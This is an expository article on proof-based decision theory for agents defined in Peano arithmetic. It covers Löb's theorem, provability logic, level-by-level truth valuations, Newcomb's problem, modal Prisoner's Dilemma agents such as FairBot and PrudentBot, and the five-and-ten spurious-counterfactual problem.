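# Agents that decide by proof in Peano arithmetic: how they value outcomes and how probable those outcomes can be

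## What does an agent need in order to decide by proof?

Proof-based decision theory studies idealised agents that choose an action by looking for proofs about what each action leads to. In its purest version, the agent and its surroundings are both sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. An action sentence A is true exactly when the agent takes a given action, and a utility sentence U is true exactly when the agent gets a given outcome. The agent acts on what PA proves about how A and U are related.

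Nobody proposes to build an agent that decides by proof. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who worked out much of the theory, asks what the correct decision is if reasoning uses no time or computing power, and disclaims any interest in modelling human choice or in efficient algorithms.

### One action taken, several to compare

Comparing possible actions is difficult for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the problem in a simple case, where a deterministic procedure sits inside a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, but to choose well it has to compare that action with others that it will never take. It is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took one of them.

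In a textbook problem the environment is a function: put in an action, read off an outcome. An agent inside its environment has no such function to work with, a point that *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of these obstacles, lists among the first. The two standard decision theories each supply a substitute, and Soares and Fallenstein find fault with both. Evidential decision theory takes the probability of each outcome given the action. But a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives the untaken action probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Causal decision theory cuts the action loose from its causes and sets it by hand. This requires a causal diagram in which the action is a single node, and it ignores ties that are logical and not causal. If two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma,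 the causal recipe varies one agent's move while it holds the other's fixed, although the two moves cannot differ. (Many decision theorists accept the resulting advice to defect. Soares and Fallenstein do not.)

Logic's own "if", the material conditional A → U, is false only when A is true and U is false. This makes it a poor way to compare actions, because every conditional about an untaken action is true. A commenter on one of Slepnev's early posts gave roughly this example. Action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent believes "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It therefore takes action 2 and gets 995 less than it could have, even though both beliefs are true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

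Under this proposal, the agent considers a conditional only if it is provable, not merely true. In the example, a short proof from the description of the world gives "if action 1, then 1000". An outcome u is a provable consequence of action a when PA proves "if A=a then U=u". *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes an agent that searches for such proofs, picks the largest payoff it has found, and returns the matching action. Most of the theorems it finds have false antecedents, but the agent makes the antecedent of the chosen theorem true by acting on it. If the proof system proves only truths, the agent then receives the payoff stated in that theorem. This guarantee covers only the chosen action. For a rejected action, the conditional means only that a proof of it exists. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves every conditional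 about that action, including absurd ones.

The approach grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed that a decision algorithm choose its output by the logical consequences of that output, including those for programs that never call the algorithm but contain something equivalent to it. The theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT); Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it did not yet use the name. Dai left the hard part, working out the consequences, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Slepnev's 2010 agent replaced with a search for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, removed this arbitrary length limit. That version, which he credits jointly to himself and Vladimir Nesov, gives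 the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. A few weeks later Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote the agents as formulas of PA instead of programs and set out the proofs in full. These agents are exactly defined, but no computer could run them.

### Arithmetic about proofs

A sentence of arithmetic can describe an agent that consults proofs only if arithmetic can express statements about proofs. PA's axioms concern only zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition, multiplication and induction, but in 1931 Gödel showed how to code sentences as numbers. One simple scheme gives each symbol a number and uses these numbers as exponents of successive primes, so that a string of symbols numbered 3, 1, 4 gets the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000. Factorising the code recovers the string.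 A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it has a code too. A mechanical check can determine whether the number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x, and PA can express that check as a relation between numbers, Proof(p, x).

The code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝, and □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)". What follows depends on distinguishing □φ from the claim that PA proves φ. That claim is made about PA from outside it, while □φ is itself an arithmetical sentence about the existence of a number, and PA may or may not prove that sentence.

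Three facts connect the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them as Löb's derivability conditions:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because an actual proof has a code, and PA can reproduce the finite computation that checks it. The second amounts to joining two proofs end to end. The third is the argument for the first, carried out inside PA. The first condition differs from the sentence φ → □φ, which would mean that φ is provable if it is true. PA does not prove that sentence for every φ, and for some φ it is false. The list also omits the converse, □φ → φ, for a reason that takes longer to explain.

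### Sentences that refer to each other

The agent's action depends on what PA proves about the action and the payoff, and the payoff depends on the action. Written down naively, that is a circular definition. The diagonal lemma makes it respectable. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves

B ↔ C(⌜B⌝).

B is equivalent to the claim that B's own code has the property C. To construct B, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula with one free variable and returns the code of the sentence formed by substituting the formula's own code for that variable. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Now let m be the code of the formula C(d(x)), and substitute m for x to get the sentence C(d(m)), which we call B. By the definition of d, d(m) is the code of the sentence formed by substituting m into the formula with code m. That sentence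 is B, so B is C applied to B's own code.

For example, let C(x) be "no number codes a proof of the sentence with code x". The lemma gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, and so would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

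The same lemma handles an agent and its world. Suppose the description of the world is a formula W with a gap in it where the action sentence goes, so that U is W(A), and suppose the agent's rule is to take the action if PA proves A → U. Anyone who has the code of A can compute the code of A → W(A). The rule is therefore a property of A's code, and the lemma yields a sentence A with

A ↔ □(A → W(A)).

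Filling the gap then gives U. Slepnev justifies this on the grounds that every self-reference occurs inside the quotation marks that Gödel numbers provide. This restriction matters because no consistent theory proves A ↔ ¬A for any A, so no agent can act exactly when it does not act. But an agent can act exactly when PA proves that it does not, and a rule of this form, called the chicken rule, is useful.

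The lemma guarantees that a self-referential equation has a solution. If the equation is built from □ and the ordinary connectives, and the self-reference stays under □, then any two solutions are provably equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved this independently in 1975. An algorithm can also find a solution that contains no self-reference. For G, that solution is the sentence "PA is consistent".

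### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the counterpart of G, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. This means that H is equivalent to its own provability. At first, either answer seems consistent, because H is true if it is provable and false if it is not.

Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Since PA proves □H → H, it proves H, so the Henkin sentence is true. The proof of the theorem starts from the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ, then uses the diagonal lemma once and the three conditions in turn.

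1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. By the first two conditions, PA proves □B → □(□B → φ).
3. By the second condition, PA proves □B → (□□B → □φ).
4. The third condition gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □φ.
5. The assumption turns this into □B → φ.
6. By step 1, □B → φ is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, and by the first condition it proves □B.
7. Steps 5 and 6 together give φ.

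PA can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it also proves the formal version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Löb's theorem has two quite different effects on agents, one of which is constructive. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, just as Henkin's sentence looked as if it could be either true or false. But FairBot's definition gives PA a proof of "if it is provable that FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates, so both copies do. Patrick LaVictoire had this sort of case in mind in a note on why researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) keep citing a theorem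 from 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes him as saying that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

The other effect is that an agent reasoning in PA can't have the general principle "whatever PA proves is true", though the principle would be desirable. PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, so these instances add nothing.

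When φ is a contradiction, ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, "PA does not prove a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same is true of any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. By the first incompleteness theorem, every such system also has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

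If PA is consistent, it never proves that any sentence is unprovable in PA. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ. If PA also proved ¬□φ for some φ, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of DefectBot, which always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but not that "DefectBot cooperates" is unprovable in PA. So if an agent's rule is "take action a if PA proves φ, otherwise take b", PA never proves that the agent takes b, even when the agent does take b.

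### True, provable, consistent, sound

The terms "true", "provable", "consistent" and "sound" are easy to confuse. A sentence is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is provable if it has a finite derivation from the axioms. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound.

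The standard example of a consistent but unsound theory is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound. The theory is still consistent, because deriving a contradiction from it would give a PA proof that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Slepnev at first missed this distinction. In his 2011 post, he claimed that if the proof system S proved the agent would not take an action, and the agent then took it, S would be inconsistent. A reader, Misha, objected, and Slepnev changed the word to "unsound". S has proved something false in this case, but to derive a contradiction, one must also show that S proves that the agent takes the action.

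A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary numbers form the standard model of PA. Gödel's completeness theorem, the main result of his 1929 dissertation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*), states that every consistent first-order theory has a model. PA therefore proves exactly the sentences that hold in all of its models. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" also has a model, because it is consistent even though its added axiom is false.

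That model contains an object p that satisfies "p codes a proof of ⊥". For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of ⊥, so p is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. It is a non-standard number, larger than all of them. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, a page on a mathematics-explanation site, describes the "proof" that p codes as having infinitely many steps. The model still satisfies every axiom of PA, so no PA proof can exclude it.

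An agent's actual behavior is described by the standard model, where □φ is true exactly when φ has a real proof. But PA proves only what holds in every model, and in some models a fake proof makes □φ true even though φ has no real proof. Because the agent's rule refers to □, its proofs about itself must also hold in models where it acts on a fake proof.

These models can be ranked by which of a series of consistency statements hold in them. Let Con_1 be "PA is consistent", and let Con_(n+1) be "PA plus Con_n is consistent". Each statement implies the ones before it. Barasz and colleagues build the corresponding tower of theories and write Con_n as ¬□…□⊥, with n boxes. Nisan's theorems about how his agent behaves assume Con_2, which is stronger than the consistency of PA but weaker than its soundness.

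A model of PA is at level n if Con_n holds in it and Con_(n+1) fails. If PA is sound, every Con_n is true of the ordinary numbers, so they have no level. But every level has models. PA plus Con_n is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con_(n+1), and adding the negation of Con_(n+1) keeps it consistent. At level 0, the statement that PA is inconsistent, □⊥, is true. □φ is then true for every φ, so an agent there has a "proof" of whatever it looks for. At level 1 there is no "proof" of a contradiction, but there is still a "proof" that PA is inconsistent.

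## How do sentences about actions and outcomes get their truth values?

A sentence of arithmetic does not run, so an agent that is a sentence decides by being true or false. To find its decision, one has to work out the truth value of the action sentence A together with that of the utility sentence U. Slepnev begins with about the smallest problem that contains a decision, the question "Would you like some chocolate?" A is true if the agent says yes, and U is true if it gets chocolate. In his first version a "yes" earns chocolate and a "no" earns nothing, and the agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

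U ↔ A
A ↔ □(A → U)

The diagonal lemma gives closed sentences (sentences without free variables) for which PA proves both lines. Given U ↔ A, the conditional A → U is equivalent to the tautology A → A, so PA proves it. PA therefore also proves □(A → U), from which it derives A and then U. The agent says yes and gets its chocolate, and PA proves that this happens.

Now suppose that "no" earns the chocolate, so that U ↔ ¬A. The conditional A → U becomes A → ¬A, which is a long way of writing ¬A, and the agent's rule shrinks to

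A ↔ □¬A.

The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that it says no. PA can simplify this to A ↔ □⊥. Assume A, which means □¬A. The third derivability condition gives □□¬A, and since □¬A is equivalent to A, □A follows. PA then proves both A and ¬A, which gives □⊥. Conversely, a contradiction implies everything, so □⊥ gives □¬A and hence A. If PA is consistent, A is false, so the agent says no and gets the chocolate again. PA then cannot prove ¬A, because ¬A is equivalent to PA's own consistency.

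Slepnev remarks that it feels as if A is trying to make U true. The outcome supports him, though in the second version the rule searches only for a reason to say "yes", and the agent says "no" if the search fails. If nobody ever gets chocolate (U ↔ ⊥), then A → U again amounts to ¬A, and A is again equivalent to □⊥. So A is the same, up to provable equivalence, whether saying "no" gets the agent chocolate or nothing does. Slepnev's post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) goes through the four ways in which a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no action by truth table alone, and the agent gets the good outcome in every case where one exists. One search and a default are enough for two actions. With more actions or outcomes, the rule needs more searches, and a method becomes useful.

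### Provability logic

The two chocolate arguments used only the propositional connectives and a few rules for □, and no facts about numbers. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) consists of just these connectives and rules. Its formulas are built from propositional variables, connectives and □. Its axioms are the tautologies, the second derivability condition and the formal version of Löb's theorem. Its rules are modus ponens and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ.

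A GL formula becomes a sentence of PA when we read □ as "PA proves" and replace its variables with sentences of arithmetic. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every such sentence. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that if PA proves every such sentence, GL proves the formula. *A primer on provability logic* (2014) concludes that readers don't need to memorise GL's axioms, because they can reason about what PA proves instead.

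A formula is modalised in a variable p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. The formula □(p → q) is modalised in both variables, while p ∧ □q is modalised only in q. The fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin covers a single equation p ↔ F(p) with F modalised in p. A decision problem usually has several action sentences that refer to each other, so it needs the version for systems of equations, which the primer also states. If F₁ to Fₙ are modalised in all of p₁ to pₙ, a computer program can find formulas without self-reference that solve every equation pᵢ ↔ Fᵢ at once. A reader's proof beneath the primer works much like solving simultaneous equations in algebra, by solving the first equation for p₁ in terms of the other variables, substituting the answer into the remaining equations, and repeating.

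Uniqueness also covers solutions that aren't written in modal form. If any sentences of arithmetic provably satisfy the equations, however complicated they are, PA proves them equivalent to the modal solutions. We can therefore use GL to reason about agents. An agent's actual sentence is a vast statement about Gödel numbers, but we only need to know which equation it satisfies.

Unlike PA, GL is also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. Slepnev counts decidability as an advantage of the modal version over his earlier proof-searching programs. The general decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so the procedure can be very slow in the worst case, but the primer's guess is that the formulas for agents are short enough for this not to matter.

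### From a program to a formula

People find it easier to describe an agent as a program than as a modal formula. Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of both the idealised-decision-theory paper and the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, wrote a tutorial on getting from one to the other, *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2014). Its example is a world that pays 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 otherwise. The agent asks a provability oracle whether "I take a1" implies "the world pays 10", and takes a1 if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it asks the same about a2, and in either case it then takes a2. The recipe has four steps:

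1. Write the agent as a program that consults the oracle only about simple statements, which may mention the program's own output.
2. Read off from the source code, by an argument that PA can carry out, an equation that the output satisfies. Every mention of the output on the right-hand side comes from an oracle call, so the equation is modalised.
3. Find a formula of GL, free of self-reference, that satisfies the same equation.
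4. Conclude by uniqueness that PA proves the program's output equivalent to that formula.

If A stands for "the agent takes a1" and U for "the utility is 10", the example gives A ↔ □(A → U) and U ↔ A. This is the chocolate problem with a reward for "yes", so A is true.

When there are several actions and outcomes, each has its own sentence, and the oracle can answer a finite list of questions of the form "is it provable that action i implies outcome j?" Fallenstein's general construction goes through every possible set of yes-answers. For each set, it writes a formula stating that exactly those conditionals are provable, then runs the agent's code on those answers to see which action results. The formula for action i joins with "or" the formulas for all the sets that lead to i. This is exact but long. Two actions and four outcomes already give eight questions and 256 sets of answers, so in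 practice people write a shorter formula.

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein used the same separation to define a decision theory and a decision problem. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one per action, modalised in all the action and outcome sentences. A decision problem is a list of formulas, one per outcome, which may mention the actions outside boxes. Substituting the problem into the theory leaves equations in the actions alone, and their unique solution is what the theory does on that problem. The different treatment of boxes reflects the fact that the world can run the agent and react to what it does, while the agent has to reason about the world because it cannot run the world that contains it.

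### Truth values level by level

The fixed-point algorithm returns a formula, and someone still has to find out whether that formula is true. The levels offer a way to get the truth value directly from the equations. Recall that a model of PA is at level n if Con_n holds in it and Con_(n+1) fails. (Con_0 can stand for any tautology.) In a model at level n, the rule for boxes is:

□φ is true exactly when φ is true at every level below n.

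Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed sentence is true there, as it should be in a model that contains a "proof" of a contradiction.

The rule follows from Löb's theorem. We use induction on the complexity of formulas, so we may assume that φ's truth value in a model depends only on the model's level. Suppose first that φ is true at every level below n. The models below level n are those in which Con_n fails, so PA proves ¬Con_n → φ. PA therefore also proves □¬Con_n → □φ. By definition, □¬Con_n is ¬Con_(n+1), which is true at level n, so □φ is true there too.

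Suppose instead that φ is false at some level m below n. Then φ excludes level m, which means that PA proves

φ → (¬Con_(m+1) → ¬Con_m).

Since ¬Con_(m+1) is the same as □¬Con_m, the part in brackets has the form □ψ → ψ, where ψ is ¬Con_m. If φ is provable, so is □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem so is ψ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → □¬Con_m, which is the same as □φ → ¬Con_(m+1). But Con_(m+1) is true at level n, because m+1 is at most n, so □φ is false there.

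This rule turns the self-referential equations into a step-by-step calculation. The value of A at level n depends on boxed sentences, whose values at level n depend only on A and U at lower levels. One can therefore fill in level 0, then level 1, and so on. U may mention A outside a box, so one computes U after A at each level. In the chocolate problem that rewards "no", A is equivalent to □¬A, and both are true at level 0. At level 1, □¬A is false because ¬A was false at level 0. It stays false at every higher level, and so does A.

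A box that becomes false stays false at every higher level, because a higher level only adds further levels at which φ has to be true. The boxes at a level determine everything else at that level. If no box changes from one level to the next, A and U do not change either, so no box can change at the level after that, and the valuation stays the same from then on. Until then, each new level turns at least one box from true to false. With k distinct boxed sentences, including nested ones, this can happen at most k times, so the valuation settles by level k.

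A sentence's settled value is its actual truth value. If PA is sound, the ordinary numbers behave as if they stood above all the levels, so a sentence that fails at any level has no real proof and its box is false. A weaker assumption than soundness is enough, because PA plus Con_k already proves the settled values. PA alone proves a sentence of this kind only if it is true at every level, from 0 upwards.

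A single sequence of levels is enough here because the agent's equations leave nothing undetermined. If the formulas contained undetermined variables, two models at the same level could give them different truth values. GL's general semantics allows for such differences by using branching arrangements of possible worlds.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem there are two closed boxes. The agent may take only box 2 ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Box 1 always contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has already filled box 2, with $1,000,000 if it predicted one-boxing and with nothing otherwise. Slepnev lets A be true if the agent one-boxes and P if the predictor predicted it, with B1 and B2 for getting the contents of each box. The world is then

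P ↔ A
B1 ↔ ¬A
B2 ↔ P.

The agent searches for proofs in PA, starting with the best outcome. If PA proves that one-boxing gets it the contents of both boxes, it one-boxes. If that search fails and PA proves that two-boxing gets it the contents of both, it two-boxes. It next runs the same two searches for getting only the million, and then searches for a proof that one-boxing gets it only the thousand. If every search fails, it two-boxes.

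Most of this rule drops out once we put in the equations for the world. Getting both boxes means B1 ∧ B2, which is ¬A ∧ A, a contradiction. "One-boxing gets both" is therefore equivalent to ¬A, and "two-boxing gets both" is equivalent to A. The third search asks whether one-boxing gets only box 2, and PA proves this trivially, so the later searches never come into play. The agent one-boxes if PA proves ¬A, two-boxes if PA does not prove ¬A but proves A, and otherwise one-boxes:

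A ↔ (□¬A ∨ ¬□A).

| Level | □¬A | □A | A (one-boxes) | B1 ($1,000) | B2 ($1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | false |
| 2 and above | false | false | true | false | true |

At level 0, every sentence of the form □φ is true, so the search for a proof of ¬A succeeds and the agent one-boxes. At level 1, □¬A is false and □A is true because A was true at level 0, so the agent two-boxes. At level 2, □A and □¬A are both false because neither A nor ¬A was true at every lower level, so the agent reaches its third search and one-boxes. The valuation takes two levels to settle, the maximum for two boxed sentences.

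So the agent one-boxes and gets the million, provided Con_2 is true. The table also gives A the closed form □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, which is true at level 0, false at level 1, and true at every later level. As Slepnev says, it is easy to prove that A and B2 are true and B1 is false, but the proof needs an assumption from outside PA. PA alone does not prove A, because A is false at level 1. Adding the assumption that PA is consistent does not help, because that assumption is true at level 1, where A is false. PA plus Con_2 does prove A.

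At the two lowest levels, the agent behaves oddly because it acts on fake proofs. At level 0 it one-boxes because of a fake proof that one-boxing will get it both boxes, and at level 1 it two-boxes because of a fake proof that two-boxing will. Both fake proofs work by "proving" that the agent does not take the action in question, so searching for the unattainable best outcome has the same effect here as an explicit chicken rule. PA cannot rule out level 1, so a probability assignment can give two-boxing some weight.

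Slepnev's adaptation of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein, extends the pattern to four actions. To get home, a driver must continue at one intersection and exit at the next, but he cannot tell which of the two he is at. He sees a coin flip at each, and the agent must decide in advance whether to continue on heads (A1) and whether to continue on tails (A2). The two flips have four possible outcomes. If both coins show the same face, the driver does the same thing twice and never gets home. He gets home on heads-then-tails if A1 ∧ ¬A2, and on tails-then-heads if ¬A1 ∧ A2. The agent first looks for a plan that provably gets him home in all four cases, then for one that does so in exactly three, and so on.

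No plan works in more than one case, so the agent's opening searches amount to checking, for each plan in turn, whether PA proves that the agent does not adopt it. At level 0 the agent adopts the first plan on the list. At level 1 the search for the first plan fails, because the agent adopted that plan at level 0, and the search for the second succeeds. The agent goes through all four plans, one per level. At level 4 no such proof remains, and the agent searches for plans that work in exactly one case. It finds A1 ∧ ¬A2 and adopts it at this and every higher level. With a fair coin this plan succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other choice of A1 and A2 does better. PA plus Con_4 proves that the agent adopts it.

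### Agents that reason about each other

Barasz and colleagues evaluated a class of Prisoner's Dilemma players, called modal agents, in this way. Whether a modal agent X cooperates with an opponent Z is given by a fully modalised formula about whether Z cooperates with X and how Z plays against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. When two modal agents play each other, their rules form a system of equations of the kind above. The system has a unique solution, so the agents' actions depend only on their formulas, not on how their code is written.

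FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □X(FairBot), where X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y". Against a copy of itself, it cooperates at level 0, and then at every later level because it cooperated at all the earlier ones. This is the Löbian cooperation described earlier, worked out in a table with one row. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone and which a player could exploit at no risk.

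PrudentBot repairs this with a second test. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and if, in addition, PA plus Con_1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. In symbols, PrudentBot(X) is equivalent to

□X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(Con_1 → ¬X(DefectBot)).

| PrudentBot's opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
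| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The table shows PrudentBot's moves. These moves, and the strength of the system needed to prove each one, agree with the theorems of Barasz and colleagues. PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Proving that it defects against DefectBot requires Con_1, and proving that it defects against CooperateBot requires Con_2.

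According to the paper, the second test must use a stronger system than the first, or PrudentBot will no longer cooperate with itself. This is because PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. If the second test required a proof in plain PA that the opponent defects against DefectBot, that cooperation would make the box false from level 1 on, and two such agents would defect against each other. The condition Con_1 avoids this by exempting level 0 from the test.

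PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent consults only its opponent's move against itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back, so the move the agent consults is the same at every level for FairBot and CooperateBot.

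A modal agent that defects against DefectBot will miss some opponents that would be worth cooperating with. The paper's example is the family WaitFairBot_K, each of which cooperates with X if and only if Con_(K+1) holds and PA plus Con_K proves that X cooperates with it. The paper claims that an agent which defects against DefectBot must fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. It omits the proof as too long, but the main argument can be stated briefly in terms of levels. WaitFairBot_K defects against everybody up to level K, because Con_(K+1) is false there. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defecting against DefectBot by level K. Its move at level K depends only on lower levels, where WaitFairBot_K behaves exactly like DefectBot, so the agent defects. This defection makes WaitFairBot_K's proof search fail at every level above K, so WaitFairBot_K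 never cooperates with the agent.

### Software and machine-checked proofs

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes what modal agents do against each other, and used it to check the paper's results. In 2014 the primer's author did not know whether the technique would also work for agents that search through outcomes, but within months Fallenstein and a colleague had extended the program to them.

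Such a program gives the right answers if its code and the theory behind it are both right. Proof assistants, which check every step of a proof mechanically, can remove much of the doubt about both. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023), in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, verified that GL is sound and complete for its possible-world semantics and built a prototype theorem prover for it. For Lean 4, a newer proof assistant, the *Foundation* library includes both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* package was updated in July 2026. The closest match to the calculations above is the Lean development ModalAgents (Berns, 2026), which formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with no limit on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*,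 call it the nearest predecessor of their own work.

Duclaux and colleagues formalise players that a computer could in principle run, because each one searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. Barasz and colleagues had written that bounded versions of all their tools exist, and that all their theorems hold for these versions with the right parameters. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, called it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to give bounded versions of every modal agent. The 2026 formalisation, about 159,000 lines of Lean that language models mostly wrote and Lean's kernel checked, supports some of that caution. Bounded FairBots do cooperate with each other once k is large enough, but the required size of k is still unknown. Levine (2026) lists it as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for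 mathematicians.

Failed searches are the difficulty for a player with a budget of k symbols. The level method looks up the truth value of "PA does not prove φ" like any other, and PrudentBot handles such facts by moving to the stronger system PA plus Con_1. The player with a budget can only move to a larger budget. Duclaux and colleagues use a small program to show that a failed search can't always have a certificate within the same budget. The program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so if the proof system is sound, the search fails and the program defects. A certificate of that failure would prove that the program defects, so the search would have found it if it fitted into k symbols.

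How much longer the certificate has to be depends on how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. Because this is an open problem in logic, two of the pairings in the eight-program library that Duclaux and colleagues use for their experiments have no definite outcome.

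## How can a valid proof give an action the wrong value?

The agents that solved Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver began their searches with the best conceivable outcome. An agent that searches in a different order can fail at a much easier decision. In the five-and-ten problem, a $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. The agent cares only about money, it has the source code of itself and of the world, and its proof system proves only truths, but it may still take the $5.

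The agent can take five (A=5) or ten (A=10), and its payoff U is the amount it takes, so PA easily proves "if A=5 then U=5" and "if A=10 then U=10". The agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher one. It gives A=10 the wrong value if it uses a different provable payoff for that action.

### Refuted actions

PA refutes an action if it proves that the agent does not take it. If PA proves A≠10, then it proves "if A=10 then φ" for every sentence φ. So it proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10, but also that it gets 0 and that it gets a million. All three conditionals are true, because the agent does not take the ten.

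The converse also holds. In this world PA always proves "if A=10 then U=10". If it also proves "if A=10 then U=0", then it proves A≠10, since U cannot have two values. So PA proves "if A=10 then U=0" exactly when it proves A≠10.

"The ten pays 0" is then a spurious counterfactual, a provable conditional about an action that holds only because PA proves the action is not taken. Although the proof is valid, the conditional is useless as an estimate of what the ten would have paid. Such conditionals also arise when an agent evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that Med would yield 3, and a procedure that searches for proofs may name Med as the program's best choice.

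An absurd value does no harm if it belongs to an action the agent is right to reject. *Embedded Agency* describes a person who knows they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. That person still ends up with $10. An absurd value does harm when it belongs to the better action and makes the agent reject it.

### How the agent proves that it takes the five

PA can prove something absurd about taking the ten only if it can also prove that the agent doesn't take it. PA can prove this through Löb's theorem, even though nothing in the world's description implies it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the following derivation. PA proves each line, and an asterisk marks the lines that need information about the agent's search.

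1. A=5 → U=5, from the description of the world.
2. □(A=5 → U=5), because line 1 has a proof.
3. (∗) The agent finds that proof, and so values the five at 5.
4. □(A=5) → □(A≠10), because the agent takes only one action.
5. □(A=5) → □(A=10 → U=0), because a refuted action has every payoff.
6. (∗) □(A=5) → the agent finds the proof of A=10 → U=0, and so values the ten at 0.
7. □(A=5) → A=5, because 5 is more than 0.
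8. A=5, by Löb's theorem.

If the proof system is sound, the agent takes the five. It rejects the ten because it has a proof that taking the ten yields 0, and that proof exists because the agent rejects the ten.

If PA proves A=5, there is a proof that "the ten pays 0", but there is also a proof that the ten pays 10. The agent acts on the absurd proof only if it finds it before the other, and line 6 holds only if PA proves that it would. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same argument with the actions exchanged would prove A=10, and PA would be inconsistent.

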